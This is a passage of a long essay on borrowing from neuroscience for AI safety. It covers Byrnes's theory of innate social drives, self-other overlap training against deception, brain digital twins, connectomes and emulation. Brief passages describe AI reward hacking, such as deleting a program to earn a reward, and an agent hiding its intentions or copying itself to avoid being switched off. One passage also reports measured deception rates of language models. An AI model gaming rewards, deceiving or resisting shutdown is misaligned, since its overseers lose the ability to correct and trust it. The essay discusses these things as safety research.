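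Byrnes replied that random mixing would rule out such a head start wherever the mixing occurs, and that a learning system can favour certain patterns without containing any of them at the outset, as a convolutional network does. He also allows for learning before birth, perhaps from waves of activity in the retina. This makes his hypothesis hard to test, because almost any skill a newborn shows could come from either the brainstem or learning in the womb. But a few inborn edge detectors would not undermine his plan for AI safety, which depends mainly on the weaker claim that people learn concepts such as "friend" and "unfair" during their lives.

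### Why intelligence does not bring kindness with it

Byrnes traces every human desire, including those for friendship and justice, to the steering subsystem. He argues that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to win games by planning ahead, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero, and would never start fighting for justice. He also notes that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, just as others control aggression. Finally, he argues that a cortex that only learned to predict its inputs would have only facts about how the world is, which, as the philosopher David Hume held, cannot by themselves establish how it ought to be.

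Byrnes acknowledges that not everyone accepts Hume's principle. The MuZero example shows that a learner needs some reward, but not that kindness needs one of its own, since people might be kind only because it brings them other rewards. His best evidence that kindness needs its own reward is that some people seem to lack the usual social drives. He says high-functioning sociopaths can master science, carry out elaborate plans and correctly answer questions about what is honourable, but are not motivated by honour. He bases this partly on having known a couple of them well. If he is right, an AGI could be highly intelligent without any compassion. Sociopaths also weaken the general argument that the brain is a model of safety, because brains of much the same design can produce very different characters.

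Byrnes therefore sorts the possible drives of a future AGI into three groups:

| Kind of drive | Examples | Do people have it? | Would an AGI have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Probably curiosity, perhaps an interest in human language | Yes | Yes |
| Other human drives | Compassion, guilt, a sense of fairness, hunger, fear of spiders | Usually | Only if researchers learn how it works and persuade developers to include it |
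| Unlike anything in animals | Increasing a company's bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | No | Yes, by default |

He expects developers to choose drives of the third kind because they are easy to write and work well at first. An AI that earns reward for a rising bank balance might do useful work until it could hack into the bank's website. The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins, who also divides the brain into two parts, is less worried because he thinks an artificial cortex would have no goals of its own. Byrnes answers that nobody plans to build only a cortex. He argues that a working AGI would also need a steering subsystem, and that the AGI's safety would depend on what developers put in that subsystem.

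### From an innate signal to a learned motive

Including compassion would be difficult even for someone who knew it was an innate drive. The drive belongs to the steering subsystem, but everything a person knows about her friends is in the cortex, in unlabeled connections that formed during her life. The genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent a particular friend, or the news that he has lost his job. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, a term the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used for the question of how abstract symbols connect to what they stand for.

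Byrnes's solution relies on what he calls Thought Assessors, small groups of neurons, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, that learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions. In its simplest form, an assessor of this kind would calculate

*p* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*

and, after each experience, change its weights by

Δ*w<sub>i</sub>* = η(*y* − *p*)*x<sub>i</sub>*

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the activity of neuron *i* in the cortex, *p* is the predicted reaction, *y* is the actual reaction and η is the speed of learning. Neurons that help to predict the reaction gain influence, and the rest lose it. The steering subsystem can then respond to the prediction as well as to the original trigger. Someone who has learned to fear spiders this way feels nervous on hearing that there is one behind her, although no spider detector in her brainstem has fired.

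In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes applies this to goslings, which become attached to an object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching and then follow it around. The object is nearly always their mother, but it can be a boot or a box. He proposes the following mechanism:

1. An innate detector in the optic tectum, a visual area of the steering subsystem, reacts to anything that looks roughly like a mother. It supplies the signal *y*.
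2. During the critical hours, this signal trains an assessor to respond to whatever the gosling is seeing at the time, including details that the crude detector misses.
3. When the period ends, the steering subsystem fixes the error at zero. The weights stop changing, and from then on the assessor responds to that one object.
4. The steering subsystem issues a reward when the assessor's output is high, which happens when the gosling is close to the object and looking at it.
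5. The learning subsystem discovers which actions lead to this reward. The gosling now wants to be near its mother and can plan how to get there.

The genome only has to specify a crude detector, a time window and a few connections. Byrnes offers this as an exercise, not an established account of the goose brain. One risk for engineers is that an AI with an equally crude detector could come to care about the wrong things, like the gosling that follows a boot.

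The last step assumes that desires guide planning. *Social agency*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions this. Byrnes had used his own wish for a slice of cake as an example of planning with a learned model of the world. The post argues that he had instead learned from other people to associate thoughts of food with ordering it. If much of what looks like planning is social habit, human drives might lead to quite different behaviour in an AI that did not grow up among people.

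An engineer would also have to copy how rewards change. Food is much less rewarding to a full animal than to a hungry one, and the gosling's assessor learns for only a few hours. The songbird's error signals are clear when it practises alone but disappear when it sings to a mate. Byrnes suspects that an AGI would need innate curiosity only early in training, since it would later learn that seeking information is useful. A fixed formula that describes an adult's rewards could therefore omit the ones that shaped her development. It could also be dangerous if it left out satiation, because an AI whose reward never levelled off would always have a reason to pursue more.

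### How a circuit could respond to a friend's distress

A friend's feelings are harder for the brain to detect than a mother's outline. Byrnes starts from the overlap between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others. A person's assessor for cringing learns from events such as being punched in the stomach. When she sees a friend take a punch, some of the same neurons in her cortex fire, so the assessor produces a weaker version of the cringe signal. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is involuntary and lasts a fraction of a second.

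The steering subsystem also needs some indication that the feeling belongs to someone else. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes suggests that this works as follows:

1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking turn on a signal that means, in effect, "thinking of another person". An assessor learns to predict this signal, so a mere thought of the friend can also turn it on.
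2. The signal briefly draws attention away from the person's own bodily feelings. Her cortex's representation of feelings then settles on whatever fits the friend.
3. An assessor that has learned to recognise her own displeasure responds to this representation. Because the signal is on, the steering subsystem handles the result as the friend's displeasure.
4. The steering subsystem turns it into a reward or a punishment, depending on whether she regards the other person as a friend and how much the encounter matters to her.

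The assessor in the third step learns only while she attends to her own body. If it also learned while she watched her friend, it would soon learn that his pain does not hurt her and would stop responding.

The reward in the last step is roughly

*r* = *a* × *f* × *p*

where *p* is the other person's apparent pleasure (negative for displeasure), *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and *a* is bodily arousal, which reflects how important the encounter seems. A friend's distress gives a negative reward, so she is motivated to end it. An enemy's distress gives a positive one, because two negatives multiply to a positive.

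Byrnes thinks the same circuit explains the wish to be liked. It is especially active when someone makes eye contact or calls a person's name, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. She therefore learns to value their being pleased with her in particular. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he divides the circuit's effects into four:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
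|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: I want them to be happy | Approval: I want them to like me and give me credit |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: I want them to suffer | Provocation: I want to pick a fight |

Engineers would presumably leave out the bottom row, but even sympathy can have bad effects. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to watch, which motivates people to look away or to persuade themselves that the sufferer is unimportant, hostile or hardly a person. Sympathy can also motivate people to make others happy against their will, for example by slipping them an antidepressant. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval usually prevents this. Copying sympathy without the desire for approval could therefore produce an AI that cared about people's happiness but not about their wishes.

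Other research supports parts of this account. Decety et al. (2012) suggest that empathy in mammals probably grew out of caring for offspring, which would explain why such a circuit evolved. Heyes (2018) distinguishes an automatic form of empathy, which develops early and occurs in many animals, from a controlled form that involves working out what others think. But she argues that people acquire even the automatic form through social experience. This is compatible with Byrnes's theory, in which the overlap between self and other is learned and only the response to it is innate. If Heyes is right, though, an AI would need the right kind of social experience as well as the right circuit.

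Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the assessors, fairly confident about the shifts of attention, and much less sure of the particular social circuits, which he calls speculative and oversimplified. He still called the theory a sketch in a 2026 preprint of the same name. He does not know exactly where in the brain the "thinking of another person" signal is, but to locate it he suggests finding an innate face detector and following its outgoing connections.

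Behaviour alone is unlikely to show which reward function a brain uses, so researchers will need evidence from inside the brain. In a 2014 experiment by Bartal and colleagues, rats freed trapped rats, but only those they felt friendly towards. This could be compassion, but Byrnes points out that a rat might just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. In 2000, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that many different reward functions can account for the same behaviour, including one that rewards every outcome equally.

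### Why inspecting the AI would not be enough

Developers might hope to avoid all this by letting an AGI learn whatever it learns and then reading its motives from its network. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms people can understand, has a similar aim. Byrnes supports this research but warns against depending on it.

His first reason is that some of what the network learns may have no description in words. A charismatic salesperson relies on thousands of habits that no one could list, and an AGI's knowledge would be similar. Another reason is scale. If the network holds millions of concepts, an explanation that takes careful study is of limited use. An AGI that resembled a brain would also keep learning, so developers would have to pause it repeatedly to check whether its desires had changed. A company that did this would risk losing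 to a less careful competitor that let its AGIs run without pauses.

These reasons are not equally strong. Other AI systems could do much of the reading, which would help with scale, but people would then have to trust those systems. Continual learning is a more serious obstacle, because a finding about the network could soon be out of date. The point about competition is true, but it applies to any safety measure that takes time, including waiting for neuroscientists to work out how compassion works.

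For a similar reason, Byrnes doubts that a good upbringing would be enough. Developers could raise an AGI in a carefully chosen environment, but it would keep learning after it left. He compares it to a child who grows up, moves to a distant city and finds that different habits suit her better. He thinks the AGI's behaviour in the long run would depend on its reward function and the real world, and hardly at all on its upbringing.

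### Whether this applies to language models

Today's language models often follow instructions sensibly, although nobody has given them human social drives. Byrnes argues that this is because their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation. They learn to predict what people write and then write it themselves. He calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and says nothing in biology works the same way, not even human imitation.

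An AI that learns mainly from rewards has no such head start and may find a shortcut to the reward. If its designers ask it to remove a certain kind of fault from a program, it could earn the reward by deleting the program. A language model usually understands that this is not what they meant, though Byrnes grants that it sometimes cheats too. He expects AGI to learn mainly from rewards, so he does not think the good behaviour of language models is much evidence of how AGI will behave.

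Developers of reward-driven agents deal with such problems by trial and error. They train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if necessary, and adjust the reward. Byrnes expects this to keep working until an agent can plan well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle. It might then hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere. Until that point the method would seem to be working well, so developers would have little warning.

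The weakest part of this argument is Byrnes's claim that imitation also limits what language models can do. He wrote in January 2026 that they cannot really work things out beyond what people already know. That is hard to maintain now that they produce original research. But his worry about rewards may still apply to them. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, and the more of a model's behaviour comes from that training, the more its behaviour depends on exactly what developers reward.

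Many AI researchers think that large language models will not need to keep learning or to have a separate model of the world. Marblestone accepts that if they are right, Byrnes's theory has little relevance to AI safety.

### Other ways to borrow animal motives

Marblestone nevertheless wants neuroscientists to look for the brain's training signals. His essay's title, "The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience", alludes to Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, that simple methods with more computation and data outperform designs based on human insight. Marblestone thinks the brain may still be useful for deciding what goals a system should learn, because a large supply of data does not determine them. He suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. This would probably take years and require very large brain-mapping projects, and he warns that even a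 perfect understanding of how people are steered might not apply to a superintelligent machine.

He also mentions a suggestion by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who became more hopeful about AI after considering maternal instinct. A baby strongly influences its mother's behaviour, even though she is far more intelligent and powerful. Marblestone calls the idea "wacky-sounding" but thinks Byrnes's framework could turn it into a research programme, since neuroscientists can study the circuits behind maternal care.

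Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay made an earlier proposal of this kind in *Mammalian Value Systems*. They analysed human values as a combination of emotional systems that people share with other mammals, human cognition, and thousands of years of culture. For the emotional systems, they drew on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven: seeking, fear, rage, lust, care, panic and play. A list like this could help with the problem that Ng and Russell identified, because an AI inferring people's values would have fewer possibilities to consider. Engineers would still have to choose which systems to copy, and few would want to include rage. Sarma and Hay later joined Adam Safron in calling for a systematic effort to repeat the key experiments on human values, since much of psychology had proved hard to replicate.

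The evolutionary curriculum in Mineault and colleagues' roadmap would instead take AI through stages like those of animal evolution, in the hope that it would acquire similar instincts. Byrnes thinks evolution put instincts in a system separate from the cortex, rather than pre-training the cortex much as engineers pre-train a network. He cites the worm *C. elegans*, which has one pathway for innate responses to smells and another for learned ones. If he is right, a curriculum that trained a single network might teach it social behaviour without giving it a lasting reason to behave that way.

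Zador's other suggestion, to learn from animal domestication, fits Byrnes's theory better. By choosing the tamest animals, breeders probably changed what later generations found frightening or rewarding. Comparing dogs with wolves would also be an example of the research Marblestone recommends.

### Making a model represent others as it represents itself

None of these proposals have been tested in AI, but researchers have tried a different method, inspired by empathy, on language models. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio described it in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). They started from the finding that feeling pain and seeing someone else in pain produce partly overlapping brain activity. They reasoned that a deceptive AI has to represent itself and its victim differently, so reducing that difference might make it more honest.

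They gave a model pairs of prompts that were alike except that one concerned the model and the other concerned someone else. They then trained it to reduce

*L* = mean of (*A*<sub>self</sub> − *A*<sub>other</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

where *A*<sub>self</sub> and *A*<sub>other</sub> are the model's internal activity on the two prompts. Nothing in this formula mentions honesty. To test the result, they told the model that a burglar wanted to steal its most valuable possession and asked which of two rooms it would send him to. Sending him to the room with the cheap item counted as deception.

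| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys-78B-Orpo-v0.1 | 100% | 2.7% |

The models' scores on a general conversation test changed little. The effects are large for so little training, but there is a simpler explanation than empathy. A model whose goal was to get the valuable item would go to the room that contained it. Training the model to process the burglar's situation like its own could lead it to name the same room, without making honesty any more of a goal. The scenario is also an odd test of good character, since many decent people would lie to a burglar.

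Such training should also have a limit, because a model needs some distinction between self and other to help people, as well as to deceive them. An assistant has to allow for the possibility that its user has different information or preferences, which it could not do if it represented itself and the user identically.

Byrnes's argument in *Social drives 1* suggests another difficulty: a desire persists only if it keeps predicting reward, and the brain otherwise soon unlearns it. A person might at first enjoy a stranger's good fortune because it resembled her own, but she would learn to tell the two apart unless an innate drive also rewarded her for the stranger's happiness. A language model whose weights stay fixed after training would keep whatever overlap it had between self and other, but an AI that kept learning from its own rewards might lose it unless those rewards also depended on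 how people were doing.

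## Simulating brains, from visual cortex to whole animals

An engineer who wants to copy the brain's social drives has to find them first. A complete simulation of a person's brain would contain those drives whether or not anyone had found them, so some people have long seen it as a safe, if laborious, route to AGI. Nobody can build one yet, but researchers have simulated smaller systems. Mineault and colleagues sort this work by what a model has to reproduce:

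| Kind of model | What it has to reproduce | What researchers build it from |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twin of a sensory area | How the area's neurons respond to sights, sounds or touch | Recordings of neurons |
| Embodied digital twin | A whole animal, including its senses, brain activity, movements and effects on its surroundings | Recordings, measurements of behaviour and a simulated body |
| Biophysically detailed model | The cells and connections that produce the activity | A wiring diagram and the electrical and chemical properties of cells |

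The safety argument for copying a person also depends on the difference between simulation and emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a system that gives the same outputs as the original by any means, and an emulation as one that gives them because it has the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary could simulate her writing. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation of her brain would remember the event or say that it couldn't remember it.

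### Digital twins of the visual cortex

A visual digital twin usually has two parts. The core is an artificial network that turns an image into a list of features, and all the recorded neurons share it. Each neuron also has its own readout, a set of weights that predicts its response from those features. In its simplest form, the prediction for neuron *n* is

*r<sub>n</sub>*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>nk</sub>c<sub>k</sub>*(*x*)

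where *c<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) is the strength of feature *k* in image *x* and *w<sub>nk</sub>* is that feature's weight for the neuron. Researchers train both parts together. If the core captures what the area does in general, they can add a new neuron just by finding its weights.

To find out how much recording a good twin needs, Mineault and colleagues combined the results of ten studies. They measured quality by the fraction of explainable variance explained (FEVE), which leaves out random variation that no model could predict. In all three areas they looked at, it followed the curve

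FEVE = σ(*a* log *t* + *c*)

where *t* is the recording time, *a* and *c* are constants fitted to the data, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Each doubling of the recording time therefore multiplies the ratio of explained to unexplained variance by the same factor. It takes as many doublings to get from 80% to 94% as from 50% to 80%.

By this formula, a twin should reach 80% after about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4. A session with Neuropixels probes lasts at most 3 or 4 hours, so the V4 recordings would take several days. These estimates are a best case, because the studies mostly used still photographs and tested the twins on images like those in their training data.

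A poor core limits every neuron that depends on it. Mineault and colleagues describe this with a second formula:

FEVE = *R*<sup>2</sup><sub>core</sub> σ(*a* log *t* + *b* log *R*<sup>2</sup><sub>core</sub> + *c*)

Here *R*<sup>2</sup><sub>core</sub> is the most the core could explain with unlimited data from the neuron. If it is 0.6, the twin can never explain more than 60%. Cores also improve slowly. In one mouse study, the constant *a* was 1.13 for readouts, and the core's equivalent was 0.15. But a core can learn from many animals, while a readout needs data from its own neuron.

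In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) showed how much this helps. They trained a core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching natural videos. Other parts of the model accounted for where each mouse was looking, whether it was running and how wide its pupils were. The researchers then froze the core and fitted the rest of the model to four new mice.

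One test used drifting patches of stripes, which had not appeared in any of the training data. Given 16 minutes of a new mouse's responses to video, the model made predictions that had a correlation above 0.55 with the real responses, after correcting for noise. A model trained only on the new mouse needed more than an hour of data to do as well (76 minutes, according to the roadmap). For natural videos, the shared core cut the data needed to pass a correlation of 0.65 from over 60 minutes to under 30. This is good evidence that a twin can predict responses to unfamiliar kinds of image. But none of the six kinds of test image was adversarial, and adversarial images matter most for using a twin to make classifiers robust.

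Researchers can also study a twin after the brain area it models is gone. In the MICrONS project, which Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) describe in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, researchers recorded neurons in a mouse and then sliced up the same tissue to map its wiring. They can now run new experiments on the twin and compare the results with the map. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons with similar responses to videos are more likely to be connected, even across different visual areas.

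Mineault and colleagues propose using mechanistic interpretability on digital twins to find the source of the brain's robustness. An AI could also use a digital twin of human vision to predict what a person will see. However, a twin of the visual cortex has no goals, so engineers can't learn from it how to give an AI good ones.

### Virtual animals

An embodied twin has to model how an animal's actions change what it senses next. Aldarondo and colleagues trained an artificial network to move a simulated rat's body the way real rats move. According to the roadmap, the network's activity came to resemble activity in the brain circuits that control a real rat's movements.

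Researchers also train models to predict a brain's next state from its earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next token. This may not require recording every neuron, because much of the activity is redundant. Mineault and colleagues estimate that recordings contain about 30 independent patterns of activity in the worm *C. elegans*, which has roughly 300 neurons, and hundreds in a young zebrafish. Their estimates for mice range from about 10,000 to a million, depending on the study.

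Embodied twins are hard to evaluate. Small errors grow over time, as they do in a weather forecast, so even an excellent twin will soon stop matching the particular animal it copies. The embodied Turing test avoids this problem by measuring only whether an observer can tell the virtual animal from a real one.

Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that lifelike behaviour can be misleading. They connected the wiring diagram of a worm to the simulated body of a fly, then used reinforcement learning to train another network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. A virtual person could mislead in the same way. If she seemed kind, her kindness might come from the training that joined the parts rather than from the copied brain.

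### From a wiring diagram to a working model

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each cell from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. For the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, the corrections took about 33 person-years.

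Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* how Shiu and colleagues built a working model from a fly connectome in 2024. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, which leak away over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Every neuron has the same threshold and timing. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is

*w<sub>ij</sub>* = *k* *A<sub>ij</sub>*

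where *A<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of synapses, with a minus sign if *j* inhibits *i*, and *k* is a single constant for the whole brain, which the researchers set by trial and error. Even this crude model reproduced simple behaviours involved in feeding and grooming. It probably helped that flies' brains are wired very much alike and that a fly's behaviour depends less on learning than a mammal's does.

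In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model of this type, with 139,255 neurons, to a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), this fly cannot remember anything because the model's connections do not change with experience. A newer map, of a male fly, has about 166,700 neurons and includes the nerve cord that links the brain to the body. After its release in September 2026, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find, and most of them did not simulate the full path from the senses through the connectome to movement. One fly played the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its maker had overtrained it on one song, and it made little use of what it saw.

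A connectome leaves out much of what a faithful model would need, such as the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell. It also shows the brain at one moment, without the rules by which connections change. Neuroscientists do not agree on how much detail is enough. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, and 70.5% agreed that the brain keeps long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections. But they reached no consensus on which physical features matter, or at what scale.

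The table shows how far this work had got by late 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Wiring diagram | Largest recordings | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete maps | About half of all neurons | Worms with simulated bodies that show basic behaviours |
| Young zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, with tracing under way | About 80% of the brain | Circuits for eye movements and for swimming with a moving scene |
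| Fruit fly | Complete for a female brain and for a male brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole brain, with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Very small areas, in hospital patients | Networks as large as a brain, without its real wiring |

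No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. A single modern chip could do the calculations for a model of a mouse brain made of simplified neurons, though it would not have enough memory to hold the model.

### Whether a copied person would be safe

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons why emulating human brains might be a safer path to AGI than the alternatives. People understand other people, so they could reason about an emulated brain, and it could reason about them. The emulation would have human motives and values. And because the work would need enormous investment in scanning and recording, people would know in advance that it was coming.

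The argument about values is attractive because it avoids the problem that Baker's critics raised. The copy would include the whole brain, including its faults, so nobody would have to decide what counts as a value in a brain. But the argument requires an emulation, because a model that only matched someone's behaviour could act quite differently in a new situation, like the language model asked about an event missing from the diary.

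Even a perfect copy would live in unusual conditions, which might change its values. If it ran at a thousand times normal speed, it would live through almost three years in one of our days, and nobody could follow its thoughts in real time. Mineault and colleagues reply that an emulation only has to be safer than the other ways of building AGI. This standard is fair, but it makes the case for emulation depend on how well people can align AGI built in those other ways.

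Research towards emulation could also lead to a more dangerous kind of AI before emulation succeeds. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes calls emulation before AGI desirable but unrealistic, because researchers would come to understand the brain along the way. Someone could then use that understanding to build a brain-like AI without human social drives. The danger is greater if the cortex's learning algorithm is more powerful than language models, as he still maintains in *My AGI safety research* (2026). He nevertheless favours mapping connectomes, because he expects them to reveal more about the brain's motives than about how it learns.

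*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* allows for the same exception and one more. A copy that reproduced a brain's electrical activity but not its learning might be fairly easy to make and still useful. Like the Eon fly, it could not form lasting memories, which would limit the work it could do but might also keep its values from drifting.

A copy might also have moral status. *Sims and Vulnerability*, an essay on the ethics of creating emulated minds, quotes Anders Sandberg, a leading proponent of emulation, describing the aim as software with essentially the same internal causal structure as the original brain. If that structure is enough for consciousness, which is disputed, the copy could suffer. Developers routinely alter AI systems, confine them, repeat the same test on them thousands of times and switch them off. It would be hard to justify doing this to a conscious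 copy of a person. Less faithful copies would raise fewer ethical problems, but we would also have less reason to expect them to have human values. Mineault says today's virtual flies are not conscious.

### Whether neuroscience is too slow

Digital twins of visual areas are possible with current methods, but whole brains are much further off. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. On these trends, recordings of 10,000 neurons with electrodes will be commonplace in 2035, and imaging will reach 10 million. If they continued after 2035, imaging would reach the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain in the mid-2050s, and electrodes would in the mid-2150s. Even the earlier date is optimistic, since Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent complete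 recordings of any mammal's brain for the foreseeable future.

AI may advance much faster. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Other forecasters also expect AI to match the best researchers within a few years, though some experts think it will take decades. Only the longest of these forecasts leave enough time to emulate a human brain at the current pace of neuroscience.

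Neuroscience could speed up, however, and AI is already helping. Mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm connectome and costs roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects, because of faster microscopes and AI that traces cells. With older methods, checking the map of a mouse brain by hand would have taken 300,000 to a million person-years and more than 97% of the budget. By the same estimate, a human connectome would have cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion. Newer AI tracing makes far fewer errors. Researchers are also developing molecular barcodes, combinations of proteins or genetic sequences that mark each neuron, so that software can recognise pieces of the same cell. If barcodes make human checking unnecessary and other costs fall too, Mineault and colleagues think a human connectome could be finished in under ten years for less than $1 billion.

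AI could also supply labour. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so even a modest number of AI systems capable of doing research would greatly enlarge the field. But AI is likely to speed up the mapping of dead brains more than the recording of living ones, because a year of recording from a living animal would still take a year. To compensate for having fewer recordings, researchers would have to learn to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning to do this in worms, fish and flies, where scientists can measure both these features and the neuron's behaviour, and then applying the method to mammals.

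An AI that could do most of this research might already be as capable as the AGI that emulation was supposed to make safer. People would first have to make that AI safe by some other means, and then trust it not to tamper with the emulation. Emulation could still help with later systems, or it could help if governments and companies slowed AI development, as Lifland and colleagues urge. A pause of a year or two would be enough to build better digital twins of the visual cortex, but probably not to emulate a human brain.

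## Building AI from theories of how people think

Psychologists can study how people reason by observing what they say and do, so engineers can learn from people without waiting for a map of the brain. Some researchers would build AI on the resulting theories. In one of the most influential, MIT cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues treat thinking as reasoning about probabilities. Mineault and colleagues' roadmap includes a proposal to scale up models of this kind.

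### Inferring a goal from an action

Tenenbaum and colleagues describe human knowledge as something like a set of small computer programs that simulate how the world produces what people see. The programs are probabilistic, which means they make some choices at random and can give a different outcome each time they run. A program for human behaviour might pick a goal, plan how to reach it, and carry out the plan with occasional mistakes. To understand someone, an observer works backwards from the person's behaviour to the goals that probably produced it.

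A program that already contains a lot of knowledge needs few examples to learn a new concept. In 2015, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum tested one that treats a handwritten character as a series of pen strokes. After seeing a single character from an unfamiliar alphabet, it had to find another drawing of the same character among 20. Its error rate was 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people.

Even toddlers can infer goals. In a 2006 experiment by Warneken and Tomasello, a man with his arms full of magazines walked into the closed doors of a cupboard, and many 18-month-old children opened the doors for him. To see how the inference might work, suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that he wants to put the magazines inside the cupboard and a 70% chance that he wants to put them on top. Suppose also that he would bump into the doors 60% of the time with the first goal and 10%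 of the time with the second. Bayes' rule then gives

*P*(inside | bump) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

If he now steps back and looks at the door handle, which he would do 50% of the time with the first goal and 10% with the second, the probability rises to 0.93. These figures are invented, but a fuller model would calculate them by assuming that people usually choose efficient ways to reach their goals:

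*P*(*a* | *g*) ∝ e<sup>−β*c*(*a*, *g*)</sup>

Here *c*(*a*, *g*) is the cost of reaching goal *g* by starting with action *a*, and β is how reliably the person picks the lowest-cost action.

A safe assistant would need this ability because people leave out most of what they want when they give instructions. It would also need to know when to ask. If *p* is the probability that it has understood the goal, it should act without asking only if

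*p* × (benefit if right) > (1 − *p*) × (harm if wrong)

At a probability of 0.72, the assistant should act only if the harm of a wrong guess is less than about 2.6 times the benefit of a right one. Opening a cupboard by mistake does hardly any harm, so it should go ahead. If it suspected instead that the man wanted the magazines shredded, it should ask him first.

This approach could also help with assurance, since an engineer can read the list of goals and the probability of each. But the method fails if the true goal is missing from the list. For example, the man in the experiment was only pretending to need help, yet the calculation above would still give a 93% probability that he wanted to put his magazines away. Ordinary life involves an enormous number of possible goals and plans, and someone has to write the program that contains them. In 2023, Wong, Tenenbaum and colleagues proposed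 that a language model could write it by translating a description of the situation into a probabilistic program. That would save labour, but people would have to check the translation.

### Teaching vision models which things are alike

Psychologists have also found that people organise concepts in a hierarchy, in which a poodle is a dog and a dog is an animal. Image classifiers learn the lower levels much better than the higher ones. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on features like background colour and texture.

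Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used judgments like these to retrain vision models. They started from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that people had made about pictures of 1,854 objects. Training a large model directly on so few pictures usually made it worse at other tasks, so they proceeded in three steps:

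1. They took a strong vision model, SigLIP-So400m, left its weights alone and added a layer that rearranges its output. They trained this layer to reproduce people's choices, including how uncertain people were. The model's agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%, where guessing gives 33% and the most that disagreement between people allows is about 67%.
2. They used this model as a teacher. It judged ten million sets of three photographs from ImageNet, in which two photographs came from one group of similar images and the third from another.
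3. They trained other vision models, the students, to give the same judgments as the teacher.

For photographs *i*, *j* and *k*, the teacher's probability that *i* and *j* are the most alike is

*p<sub>ij</sub>* = e<sup>*S<sub>ij</sub>*</sup> / (e<sup>*S<sub>ij</sub>*</sup> + e<sup>*S<sub>ik</sub>*</sup> + e<sup>*S<sub>jk</sub>*</sup>)

where *S<sub>ij</sub>* measures how similar its representations of *i* and *j* are. The student calculates its own probabilities, *q*, in much the same way and learns to minimise

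*L* = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*) + λ‖θ − θ<sub>0</sub>‖<sup>2</sup>

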